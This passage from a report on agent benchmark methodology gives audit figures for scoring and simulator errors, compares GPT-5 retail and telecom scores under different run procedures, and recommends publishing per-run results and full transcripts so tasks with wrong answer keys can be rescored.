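| Scoring errors | Reviewers read 60 passes and 60 failures. They rejected 2 of the passes and found 14 of the failures to be successes, for an estimated true success rate of 78%. |
| Simulator errors | 5 critical errors in 100 randomly chosen conversations |
| Baselines | Silent agent 36%, solver 100% |
| Discarded episodes | 6 of 400, all because of simulator errors, each run again |

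Small differences in procedure make scores harder to compare. GPT-5 scored 82.5 percent in retail on Inspect Evals, which used one run per task and no message limit, and 81.6 percent on the public leaderboard, which used four runs and a limit of 100 messages. In telecom, it scored 93.9 and 95.8 percent, respectively. Neither difference means much, because both are smaller than the standard errors Inspect Evals published, which were 3.6 points for retail and 2.3 for telecom. A report of benchmark scores should define its repeated-run measure. EvalScope's page describes its results as pass@k in one place and pass^k in another.

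Finally, the developer should publish the result of every run of every task. If someone later finds a wrong answer key, anyone can then recalculate the score without that task. Princeton HAL's 26-task results depend on this kind of data, and Stanford's AIMS lab publishes it for τ²-bench. Full transcripts are better because researchers can rescore them with a corrected key instead of dropping the task.
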